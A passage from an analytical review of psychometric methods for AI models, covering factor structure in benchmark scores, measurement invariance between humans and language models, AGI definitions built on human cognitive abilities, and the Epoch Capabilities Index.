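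Krakauer also finds evidence for specialisation in the correlations that remain after removing the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models become better at one thing at the expense of another.

But an average close to −0.25 follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. When the weights are equal, removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average standardised score from each of its five scores. Call the leftovers d₁ to d₅. For every model, they add up to zero:

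d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ = 0

Square both sides and average over all the models. The left-hand side becomes the five variances plus twice the ten covariances (the average products of two leftovers). If each leftover has the same variance v, and the average covariance is c, then

5v + 20c = 0

so c = −v/4. Dividing by v gives an average correlation of −0.25. With k benchmarks, it is −1/(k − 1).

Dice give the same result. If you roll five dice many times and each time subtract the average of the five from every die, the adjusted values of any two dice will correlate at about −0.25. This happens without any specialisation, because a die above the average has to be balanced by others below it.

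The real leftovers don't all have the same variance, so their average correlation need not be exactly −0.25. But −0.24 is so close to that value that the average is not evidence for or against specialisation.

The same problem affects the claim that the trade-offs are stable. Krakauer removed the first component separately in the two middle periods, using four benchmarks, and found that four of the six correlations were negative in both periods, while the other two changed sign. With four benchmarks, removing the first component is enough to bring the average correlation to about −0.33 in each period, so we should expect most pairs to be negative both times.

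How individual pairs differ from −0.25 could be informative. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, 0.53 between arithmetic and programming, and −0.80 between arithmetic and graduate science. This might reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But only about 10% of the variance was left to analyse, and the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science was 0.92 in one group of seven models and 0.13 in another, so the pattern needs checking on a larger sample.

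Krakauer also describes a "Great Rotation" of the general factor when a single model, DeepSeek V3, entered the data. The first component turned by 6.4 degrees (a cosine of 0.994), so its weights on the five benchmarks stayed almost the same.

### What the developer contributes

Hardy and colleagues had a much larger sample of more than 4,000 models and used their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared their six factor structures on many random sets of questions and preferred the bifactor model, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure on every set.

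To see how much of this was due to the benchmarks themselves, they shuffled the labels so that each question belonged to a random "benchmark", and fitted the models again. A structure that merely has more freedom to fit the data should do about as well with the shuffled labels. These are the average CFI values:

| Model | CFI |
|---|---|
| One general factor only | 0.760 |
| Bifactor, shuffled labels | 0.797 |
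| Bifactor, real labels | 0.843 |

The bifactor model improves on the single-factor model by 0.083, but nearly half of that gain (0.037) remains when the labels are meaningless. The benchmarks measure something besides the general factor, though less than the full gain suggests.

None of these values reaches the usual standard of 0.95. Answers to many pairs of questions were still correlated after Hardy and colleagues accounted for the factors. One possible reason is that some AI models are better at giving answers in the required format, which would help them on many questions without making them more intelligent. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and Hardy and colleagues say nobody has yet studied whether this happens with data from AI models.

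They then divided the variance in benchmark scores among several sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43.1%. The "contributor" accounted for 8.6%, the architecture (the model's basic design and generation) for 4.2%, and the type of tuning for 1.9%. The rest came from combinations of these sources and from unexplained differences.

The contributor category here combines the Hugging Face account that submitted the model with whether the model and its base were still available, so it does not correspond exactly to the developer. For example, someone who retrained one of Meta's models would count as a separate contributor from Meta.

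These percentages make the contributor seem less important to the general factor than it is. A general factor can come only from differences in models' overall level, which make up about 27% of the variance. The contributor accounts for about a third of that 27%, the architecture for about 15% of it, and particular combinations of contributor, architecture and tuning for nearly half.

The ranking of contributor above architecture is less certain. In a second analysis, their 90% intervals overlapped considerably, at 4–13% for the contributor and 2–9% for the architecture. When Hardy and colleagues included model size, the estimates were closer, at 7.8% and 6.3%. Contributors may differ in their data, skill or computing power, and the leaderboard doesn't record enough to separate these.

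When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general scores adjusted for such differences, only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. About 90% of those models stayed in the top tenth, however, and the two rankings correlated at 0.86 overall. The best models probably have similar scores, so small adjustments can easily reorder them. This is a good reason not to take first place on a leaderboard too seriously, but it doesn't show that the adjusted order is right, because a method that uses size and tuning to estimate ability may underrate a model that is unusually good for its kind.

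Developers' choices can also affect specific skills. Models set up to respond to instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 1.03 lower on the one specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to follow instructions may harm flexible reasoning. But these factors measure performance relative to the general factor, so a large gain on one benchmark could make others look worse. The MuSR result also varied much more between samples of questions. Comparing the same models before and after tuning would give better evidence.

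### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a clearer sign of one company's priorities. Epoch AI took benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with scores on at least eight of them, filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases, and ran a PCA.

The first component accounted for about half the variance, and the weights Epoch AI lists for it are all positive, from 0.19 to 0.30. The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on understanding videos and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

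Second components normally mix positive and negative weights, so the more interesting result is that the models at each end came from a single company. This fits Anthropic's emphasis at the time on models that carry out programming tasks independently. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the effect, though, because the models most similar to one Claude model are probably other Claude models.

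### A deep ability or many separate ones?

Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of those tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

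Hotels show how the contingent explanation could produce a general factor. Expensive hotels tend to have better food and more comfortable beds than cheap ones because they spend more on both. Ratings of food and beds would therefore correlate, even though the cook's skill doesn't make the beds comfortable. Similarly, a rich AI company can pay for better training data in law, medicine and programming, and its models will do well in all three even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others.

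The deep world is the AI version of a causal *g*. In the contingent world, the common cause is outside the models, in their developers' budgets. Thomson's sampling model, in which separate skills share some of their parts, and mutualism, in which they help one another develop, would fall somewhere in between.

The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because a company that concentrated on programming didn't get exceptional results in advanced mathematics as a side effect. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even in a deep world, if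 practice in one industry also improved a model's general ability.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on and checking whether the scores correlate with the first component. It admits that outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also tend to notice new benchmarks when the best models do badly on them, and this could bias the choice of test. A correlation near zero would be strong evidence against the deep explanation. A high correlation would be harder to interpret, because richer developers may also have trained their models on a wider range of unusual things.

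A randomised training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could give many copies of one base model the same amount of extra training, each on a different, randomly chosen mixture of subjects. They would remove anything resembling the test questions from the training data and test every copy on every subject. The copies would have the same size, date, developer and budget, so none of these could explain differences in their scores.

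| | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of extra programming practice on law scores | Law improves too | Law doesn't improve |
| Correlations between subjects across the copies | Positive, if some mixtures improve the general ability more than others | Negative on average |

The negative correlations in the contingent world arise for the same reason as those among Krakauer's leftovers. When the total amount of training is fixed, more training in one subject leaves less for the others. With five equally learnable subjects and no transfer between them, the average correlation would be about −0.25, apart from random error.

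The result would probably fall between the two extremes, so researchers would measure how much of the improvement in one subject carries over to the rest. They would also need a control group of copies trained on general text, because intensive practice in one subject can make a model forget others, and this forgetting could hide a real benefit. Small models may transfer less of what they learn than large ones, so the experiment would need base models of several sizes.

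## Do tests built for people measure the same abilities in AI systems?

Even if language models do have a general ability, a test written for people may not measure it. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving such tests to AI systems to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so no reading, even zero, would mean what it does for a person. Psychologists faced a milder version of this problem long before AI, when they wanted to give a test written for one group of people to another. They worked out what has to be true for a score to mean the same thing in both groups.

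### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith's definition, from 1993, is

F(x | θ, group) = F(x | θ)

Here F(x | θ) is the probability that a test-taker with ability θ scores x or less. Once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to shouldn't change our prediction of their score. The groups may still have different averages. If pupils at one school know more words than pupils at another, a fair vocabulary test should show it.

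In practice, researchers fit a factor model in each group and compare the results. For one test and one ability, the model is

x = α + λθ + e

where λ is the loading, e is the leftover, and α is the intercept, or the expected score of someone with θ = 0. Invariance comes in levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must match in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
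| Configural | Which tests load on which factors | The general structure of abilities |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Differences in ability within each group |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | The ability of test-takers from different groups |
| Strict | Leftover variances as well | Scores that are also equally precise |

A digit-span test shows why the levels matter. The test-taker repeats lists of digits, and the score is the length of the longest list they get right. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model still has them in its input while it answers. In this invented example, w is working memory in standard deviations from the average adult, and we generously assume that language models have a comparable ability:

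| Test-takers | Expected score | Score if w = −2 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 + w | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Models that get a fixed advantage | 8 + w | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Models that mostly copy | 8 + 0.1w | 7.8 | 8 | 8.2 |

Suppose a person and a model both score 8. The person's working memory is two standard deviations above average, in the top 2–3% of adults. A model with the fixed advantage has only average working memory. Its loading is the same as people's but its intercept is higher, so we can compare such models' scores with one another but not with people's. For a model that mostly copies, the loading differs too. Its score of 8 gives almost no information about its working memory, because a very weak model and a very strong one would score nearly the same.

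A psychologist who looked up both scores in a table of human norms would report the same working memory for the person and the model. She might also expect the model to be good at everything else that people with excellent working memory are good at.

### Which questions are hard?

Invariance can also fail for a single question. Psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting it right. In item response theory, this means the question's difficulty (b) or discrimination (a) differs between groups.

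Spelling is a likely example. Language models receive text in chunks that are often whole words, so they may have trouble with individual letters. Suppose that finding the missing letter in "do_r" has a difficulty of −2 for people and 1 for language models, with a discrimination of 1 for both. A person of average verbal ability would then have an 88% chance of success, and a model of the same ability would have a 27% chance.

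DIF is hard to detect when it affects every question equally. If every question were one unit easier for language models than for people, the models' answers would look the same as if they had one more unit of ability. Researchers therefore need "anchor" questions that they trust to work the same way in both groups. They can often find some when comparing two groups of people, but it's much less clear which questions could serve as anchors between people and AI systems.

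Changing only the language of a question can cause a lot of DIF. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard the same questions were for language models in English and in other languages. On a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions showed significant DIF across ten languages. On MMLU, the average was 32% across six languages and reached 69% for Swahili. For the questions with DIF, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points. Poor translations could account for some of this. But if changing the language affects the same test-takers this much, we can hardly assume that the questions work the same way for machines as for people.

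Comparisons also find that people and models differ in which questions are hard for them. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from 35 models' answers. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with difficulty levels from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. These levels are broad ratings rather than records of how often people got each question wrong, and this would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same questions. Still, with a correlation this low, human ratings are a poor guide to which questions are hard for models.

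Models are also imperfect judges of what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the best model's difficulty ratings for reading and writing questions scored 0.578 for agreement with the real levels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy, perhaps because they were easy for it.

### Personality questionnaires

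The most direct tests of invariance between people and AI systems come from personality research. Most personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave two Big Five questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

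Questionnaires usually include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", so someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. When answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, researchers reverse those to the second kind of statement, so that a 5 becomes a 1. The averages for the two kinds should then be about equal, and the gap between them measures how readily someone agrees with statements regardless of their content. The gap averaged near zero for about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was within the normal human range, though larger than that of 89% of people.

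For the second questionnaire, Sühr and colleagues asked each model to answer as 100 different characters, such as a keen hiker. Without the characters, a model gave nearly the same answers every time, which left almost no variance to analyse. The sixty questions form five clear groups in people's answers, one for each trait, but they didn't in any of the models' answers.

Confirmatory factor analysis supported this result, although the human data didn't fit well either. With one factor for each trait, the average CFI was 0.79 for people and at best 0.78 for GPT-4, both far below the usual standard of 0.95. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, for example splitting extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy, the CFI rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. The models had failed at the configural level, so there was no point in comparing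 loadings or intercepts.

An ordinary reliability check would not have revealed the problem. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently someone answers questions about the same trait, averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

Average scores can also make a program that ignores the questions appear to have a normal personality. A program that answers "agree" (4) to everything gets 4 on the extravert statements and 2 on the introvert ones, which are reverse-scored. Its average is 3, within the range of people's averages on the second questionnaire (2.89 to 3.66).

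Sühr and colleagues (2025) found that the same test statement had different loadings in people and in GPT-4. Among 470 people, a statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on openness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4 without an assigned character, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained about 6%. In these runs, the statement loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24).

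These results are good evidence against reading a model's questionnaire scores as a human personality profile. But the variance among people came from differences between individuals, while the variance in the models' scores came from invented characters or from chance differences between one model's answers. An analysis of many different models, each answering as itself, would match the human studies more closely. The results are also limited to three models from 2023 or earlier.

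### Intelligence tests

Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so the failures above may not carry over to tests of ability. If a model solves an equation, its answer is correct whatever the factor loadings are. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people's and models' performance can be informative, but they object to treating a model's high score as evidence of the same underlying trait as in people.

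Someone who passes the bar exam has usually learned that lawyers mustn't invent cases, so the exam doesn't need to test this. Language models have taken the bar exam too, but a passing score doesn't give the same assurance that a model won't invent cases. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

Researchers have also given models parts of Wechsler's adult intelligence test. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) turned the questions into written prompts and used the picture tests only with models that accept images. Most models did as well as or better than nearly all people on verbal comprehension and working memory. The models did worse than about nine people in ten on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns, and such a gap between abilities would be extraordinary in a person.

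The high working memory scores are hard to interpret for the same reason as the digit-span example. Low scores can be ambiguous too, because a model may either lack the ability or have misunderstood the instructions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) raises this doubt about the n-back test, in which the test-taker must spot each item that matches the one a set number of steps earlier.

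*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) also used Wechsler's test, giving eleven parts of it to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then introduced a separate set of tests designed for AI systems, which is closer to what Sühr and colleagues recommend.

Few studies have formally tested whether an ability test is invariant between people and AI systems. Most compare scores, which assumes scalar invariance without checking it. A proper test would need answers to the same questions from many people and many reasonably independent models, and the models would have to differ enough for researchers to estimate the loadings. Haznitrama and colleagues come closest to this. They found that eight of ten models didn't tend to struggle on the same versions of three cognitive tests as people. This is evidence against invariance, but the study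 compared average difficulty on a few versions of each test, not loadings.

A test may not even be invariant across AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it on extra legal material, without making it more intelligent. Another model may have reached the same score through broader training.

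### Human tests as the goal

Selmer Bringsjord, an American AI researcher, took the opposite view, that human tests are the right standard for AI because they are the best measures of intelligence available. He made this the basis of Psychometric AI, a programme that aimed to build systems that could pass all established mental tests. Requiring all of them was meant to guard against narrow tricks, since a system built for one puzzle would fail the other tests.

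A system that could pass every test of reasoning, creativity and practical skill would be very capable, even if each test measured something slightly different in machines than in people. Invariance matters most when we use a test to infer something it doesn't measure directly, and we have to infer less when we test more abilities.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* objects that developers can study the tests, work out the general form of the problems, and write the solution into a program. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. Evans himself did most of the reasoning behind its method. Adding more tests makes this harder but not impossible, because developers can study any established test.

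Besides relying on existing human tests, Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its own designers can't explain.

### Defining AGI by human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks, but researchers have not agreed on a test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The paper divides these abilities into ten domains based on CHC theory, each worth 10% of the total score. McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper.

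| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| *Total* | *27%* | *57%* |

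Each domain has parts with their own weights. In reasoning, for example, induction (finding a rule) is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to a changed rule are worth 1 each. GPT-5 missed 2 of the points for induction and the point for adapting. In memory retrieval, fluency is worth 6 points and not stating falsehoods as facts is worth 4, and neither model got any of those 4.

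Both models scored zero on storage, which covers tasks such as recalling a conversation from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which let a model reread a whole project each time instead of remembering it. They compare GPT-5 to a person with amnesia.

The official website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two scores in August 2026, though much stronger models had come out. The scores are therefore more useful for illustrating the method than for judging how close AI now is to human abilities.

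Hendrycks and colleagues point out that other weights would also be reasonable. If storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would get 44% instead of 57%. They specify kinds of task rather than one fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but also means researchers can't compare loadings or difficulties between people and models. Anyone can do the grading by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory.

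### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. The proposed alternative uses the generalised mean of the n domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more heavily. For a system that scores 80% in one domain and 20% in another, the result is 50% at p = 1, 40% as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 32% at p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's total from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% figure comes from an earlier version of the definition.

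The low totals depend heavily on the zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Counting GPT-5's memory storage as 1% instead would raise its total from 24% to about 36%. The original scores are rough judgements that can't reliably distinguish 0% from 1%, so Fourati's total is less precise than it looks.

Fourati also notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. If the puzzles had been easier, the ordinary average of 58% would have looked more accurate.

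Some jobs need every ability, and others need only a few. A brilliant assistant who forgets each conversation would be no use for a job that needs them all. No single formula for combining ability scores can be right for both kinds of job, which is a good reason to look at the profile of separate scores.

Whether AGI already exists can also depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The CHC-based definition and those based on levels of capability or on learning efficiency did not. Definitions based on economic value were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, using sources from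 2024 and 2025, so the results might differ for newer systems.

Even so, some people have announced that AGI is here. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, without specifying a definition or test.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written for Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a different list of cognitive faculties. They argue that earlier efforts didn't cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their list draws more broadly on psychology and neuroscience than CHC theory does. It has eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem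 solving and social cognition). Metacognition means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking.

Evaluators would give an AI system several private tasks for each faculty, in different formats, which would reduce the risk that a quirk of one test distorts the result. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. But the three stages of the plan don't include a check that the tasks have the same loadings in people and machines, so the percentiles could have the same problem as the digit-span scores.

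The published profiles describe imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the missing tests. The gaps are largest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The framework recommends testing whole AI systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. This makes it harder to tell whether an ability belongs to the model or to the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. A person would also do better if they could keep their notes. Psychologists have agreed rules about notes and calculators for people taking tests, but they would have to decide which version of an AI system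 corresponds to an unaided person.

### A checklist or a theory?

One use of CHC theory is as a checklist of things to test. Evaluators can use it to make sure they include memory and hearing as well as mathematics, even if AI systems work nothing like people. *AI Evaluation* points out that the usual chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception, roughly correspond to some of the theory's abilities. This is unsurprising, since people have mostly built AI to do things that people do.

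CHC theory is also a claim about correlations. Psychologists group digit span with other memory tasks because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. They can therefore give someone a few of the tests and estimate how they would do on the rest. In an AI system, doing well on one of these tasks might not predict doing well on the others. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text, a quarter of the marks for images and none for sound. Evaluators who tested only text would have greatly overestimated its working memory.

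Speed may be an even clearer example. In people, faster processing tends to go with better reasoning. But running an AI model on better chips can make it faster without improving its reasoning, and a model that takes longer to think may reason better. Burnell and colleagues left speed off their list of faculties partly because it depends on hardware.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces Hendrycks's ten domains to fluid and crystallized intelligence to keep its equations manageable. Correlations measured in people give some support for this simplification, but for machines it is an assumption that would need to be tested.

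Fourati also relies on correlations between human test scores, using the positive manifold as evidence that abilities depend on one another. Scores on AI benchmarks correlate strongly too, so there is some basis for applying this evidence to AI systems. But the test batteries that showed this were mostly text and included hardly any tests of speed or long-term memory storage, the two domains where GPT-5 scored lowest.

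### Short tests that both can take

To find out how far the factor structure found in people carries over to AI systems, researchers need people and models to answer the same questions. Benchmarks often have thousands of questions, far too many for one person. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), Gignac and Ilić argue that about 60 questions would be enough, since human intelligence tests usually have 15 to 60.

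One study used the answers of 591 models to shorten the benchmarks HellaSwag, GSM8K and Winogrande, the last of which asks what a pronoun or a missing word refers to. Scores on the short versions correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full ones, and omega, the reliability measure in the study of Humanity's Last Exam, ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. The short versions are therefore precise enough to rank most models, although two models with similar scores could easily swap ranks.

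Questions that measure models reliably may not work for people. Most adults would find nearly all of HellaSwag's everyday scenes easy, so their scores would cluster near the top. Researchers couldn't estimate loadings for people from so little variation. A useful shared test would need questions that vary in difficulty for both groups.

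## Can people and AI systems be ranked on one scale?

Few benchmarks have scores for both people and a wide range of AI models, but many test-takers have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks. Statisticians can use these overlaps to place all the test-takers on one scale. The best-known such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI designed it to compare AI models with one another, and other researchers have since tried to add people to it.

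### How the index works

The index gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory without the guessing parameter. D and α correspond to a question's difficulty and discrimination, but they describe a whole benchmark. So a model whose capability equals D should score 50% on the benchmark.

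Suppose that two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. To find out how far apart they are, we run the formula backwards:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The first model is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The second is 0.99 units below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99. The models are about 3 units apart.

The same scores would imply a different gap between two models if the benchmark had a different slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the original set of Chollet's grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Two models that scored 88% and 27% on WeirdML would be about 37 points apart on the published scale, while the same scores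 on ARC-AGI would put them about 14 points apart.

Models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model. In this invented example, both slopes are 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 27% | not tested |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

Y is 3 units above X on the easy benchmark, and Z is 3 units above Y on the hard one, so Z is 6 units above X. Y's two scores also show that the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one.

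Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities, looking for the values that best reproduce all the scores. The scores can't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by fixing the positions of its two reference models.

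In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the scores a complete table would contain. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variance on average.

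The largest prediction errors fit the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found in much the same data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

The index uses total benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions, so it also depends on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the models had answered the same questions.

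### Why one number can't fit both people and models

The index gives each test-taker a single capability, C. If test-taker A has a higher C than test-taker B, then C − D is larger for A on every benchmark, so A also has the higher expected score on every benchmark as long as the slopes are positive. B might occasionally score higher by luck, but the index can't represent a test-taker who is reliably better than another at some things and worse at others.

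People and AI models often differ in this way. On ARC-AGI-2, the later set of grid puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public, who had no training. At most ten people tried each task. One estimate puts the average person's score at 60%, while the two versions of GPT-5 mentioned earlier scored at most 18%. But on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science benchmark, GPT-5 gets most of the questions right, while skilled people with or pursuing PhDs in other fields scored only 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

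To explain the puzzle scores, people would need a higher C than GPT-5, but to explain the science scores, they would need a lower one. Changing the benchmarks' difficulties or slopes can't remove this contradiction as long as the slopes stay positive. A negative slope on one benchmark would remove it, but then more capable test-takers would be expected to do worse on that benchmark. In measurement invariance terms, the benchmarks don't have the same relative difficulty for both groups.

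In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and AI models on one scale by entering groups of people into the data as though each group were an AI model. When the lab included all the benchmarks, the average person ranked as more capable than experts with PhDs.

This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Most of the average person's scores came from common-sense benchmarks that were difficult for AI models, so high scores on them led to a high capability estimate. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests. When the lab filled in some gaps by assuming that experts would get 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved above the average person. Missing scores explain much of the strange ranking among people, but they don't explain why people beat GPT-5 on puzzles and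 lose to it on science.

For its main analysis, the lab removed eight benchmarks that were easy for people, including ARC-AGI and HellaSwag. The order then looked sensible:

| Test-taker | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another field) | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

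On this scale, AI models passed domain experts in 2025. But the lab had removed the tests on which people had the clearest advantage, so the result covers only the remaining technical and scientific benchmarks. The human scores are also sparse. The "top performer" combines the best player on GeoBench with a mathematics student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 90% on a different test, and the scale treats them as one person who is excellent at everything.

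### A scale with four skills

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four. Each test-taker has four skill levels, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄. Apart from an adjustment for guessing, the expected score is

σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where d is the benchmark's difficulty. Even two skills are enough to remove the contradiction. Suppose that a person has 2 units of puzzle skill and −1 of science skill, and a model has the reverse. A puzzle benchmark has loadings of 1 on puzzle skill and 0.2 on science skill, a science benchmark has the reverse, and both have a difficulty of 0.

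| | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Person | σ(2 − 0.2) = 86% | σ(0.4 − 1) = 35% |
| Model | σ(−1 + 0.4) = 35% | σ(−0.2 + 2) = 86% |

In this formula, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which doing well on a benchmark requires all of its skills at once, as in process overlap theory, but the estimates never stabilized.

The lab fitted nine groups of people alongside the AI models, from the average person to committees of experts, with two groups of high school students. It named each skill after looking at which benchmarks depended on it most purely. These are the results for the best AI models at the end of August 2026:

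| Skill | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions, FrontierMath | Above all nine groups |
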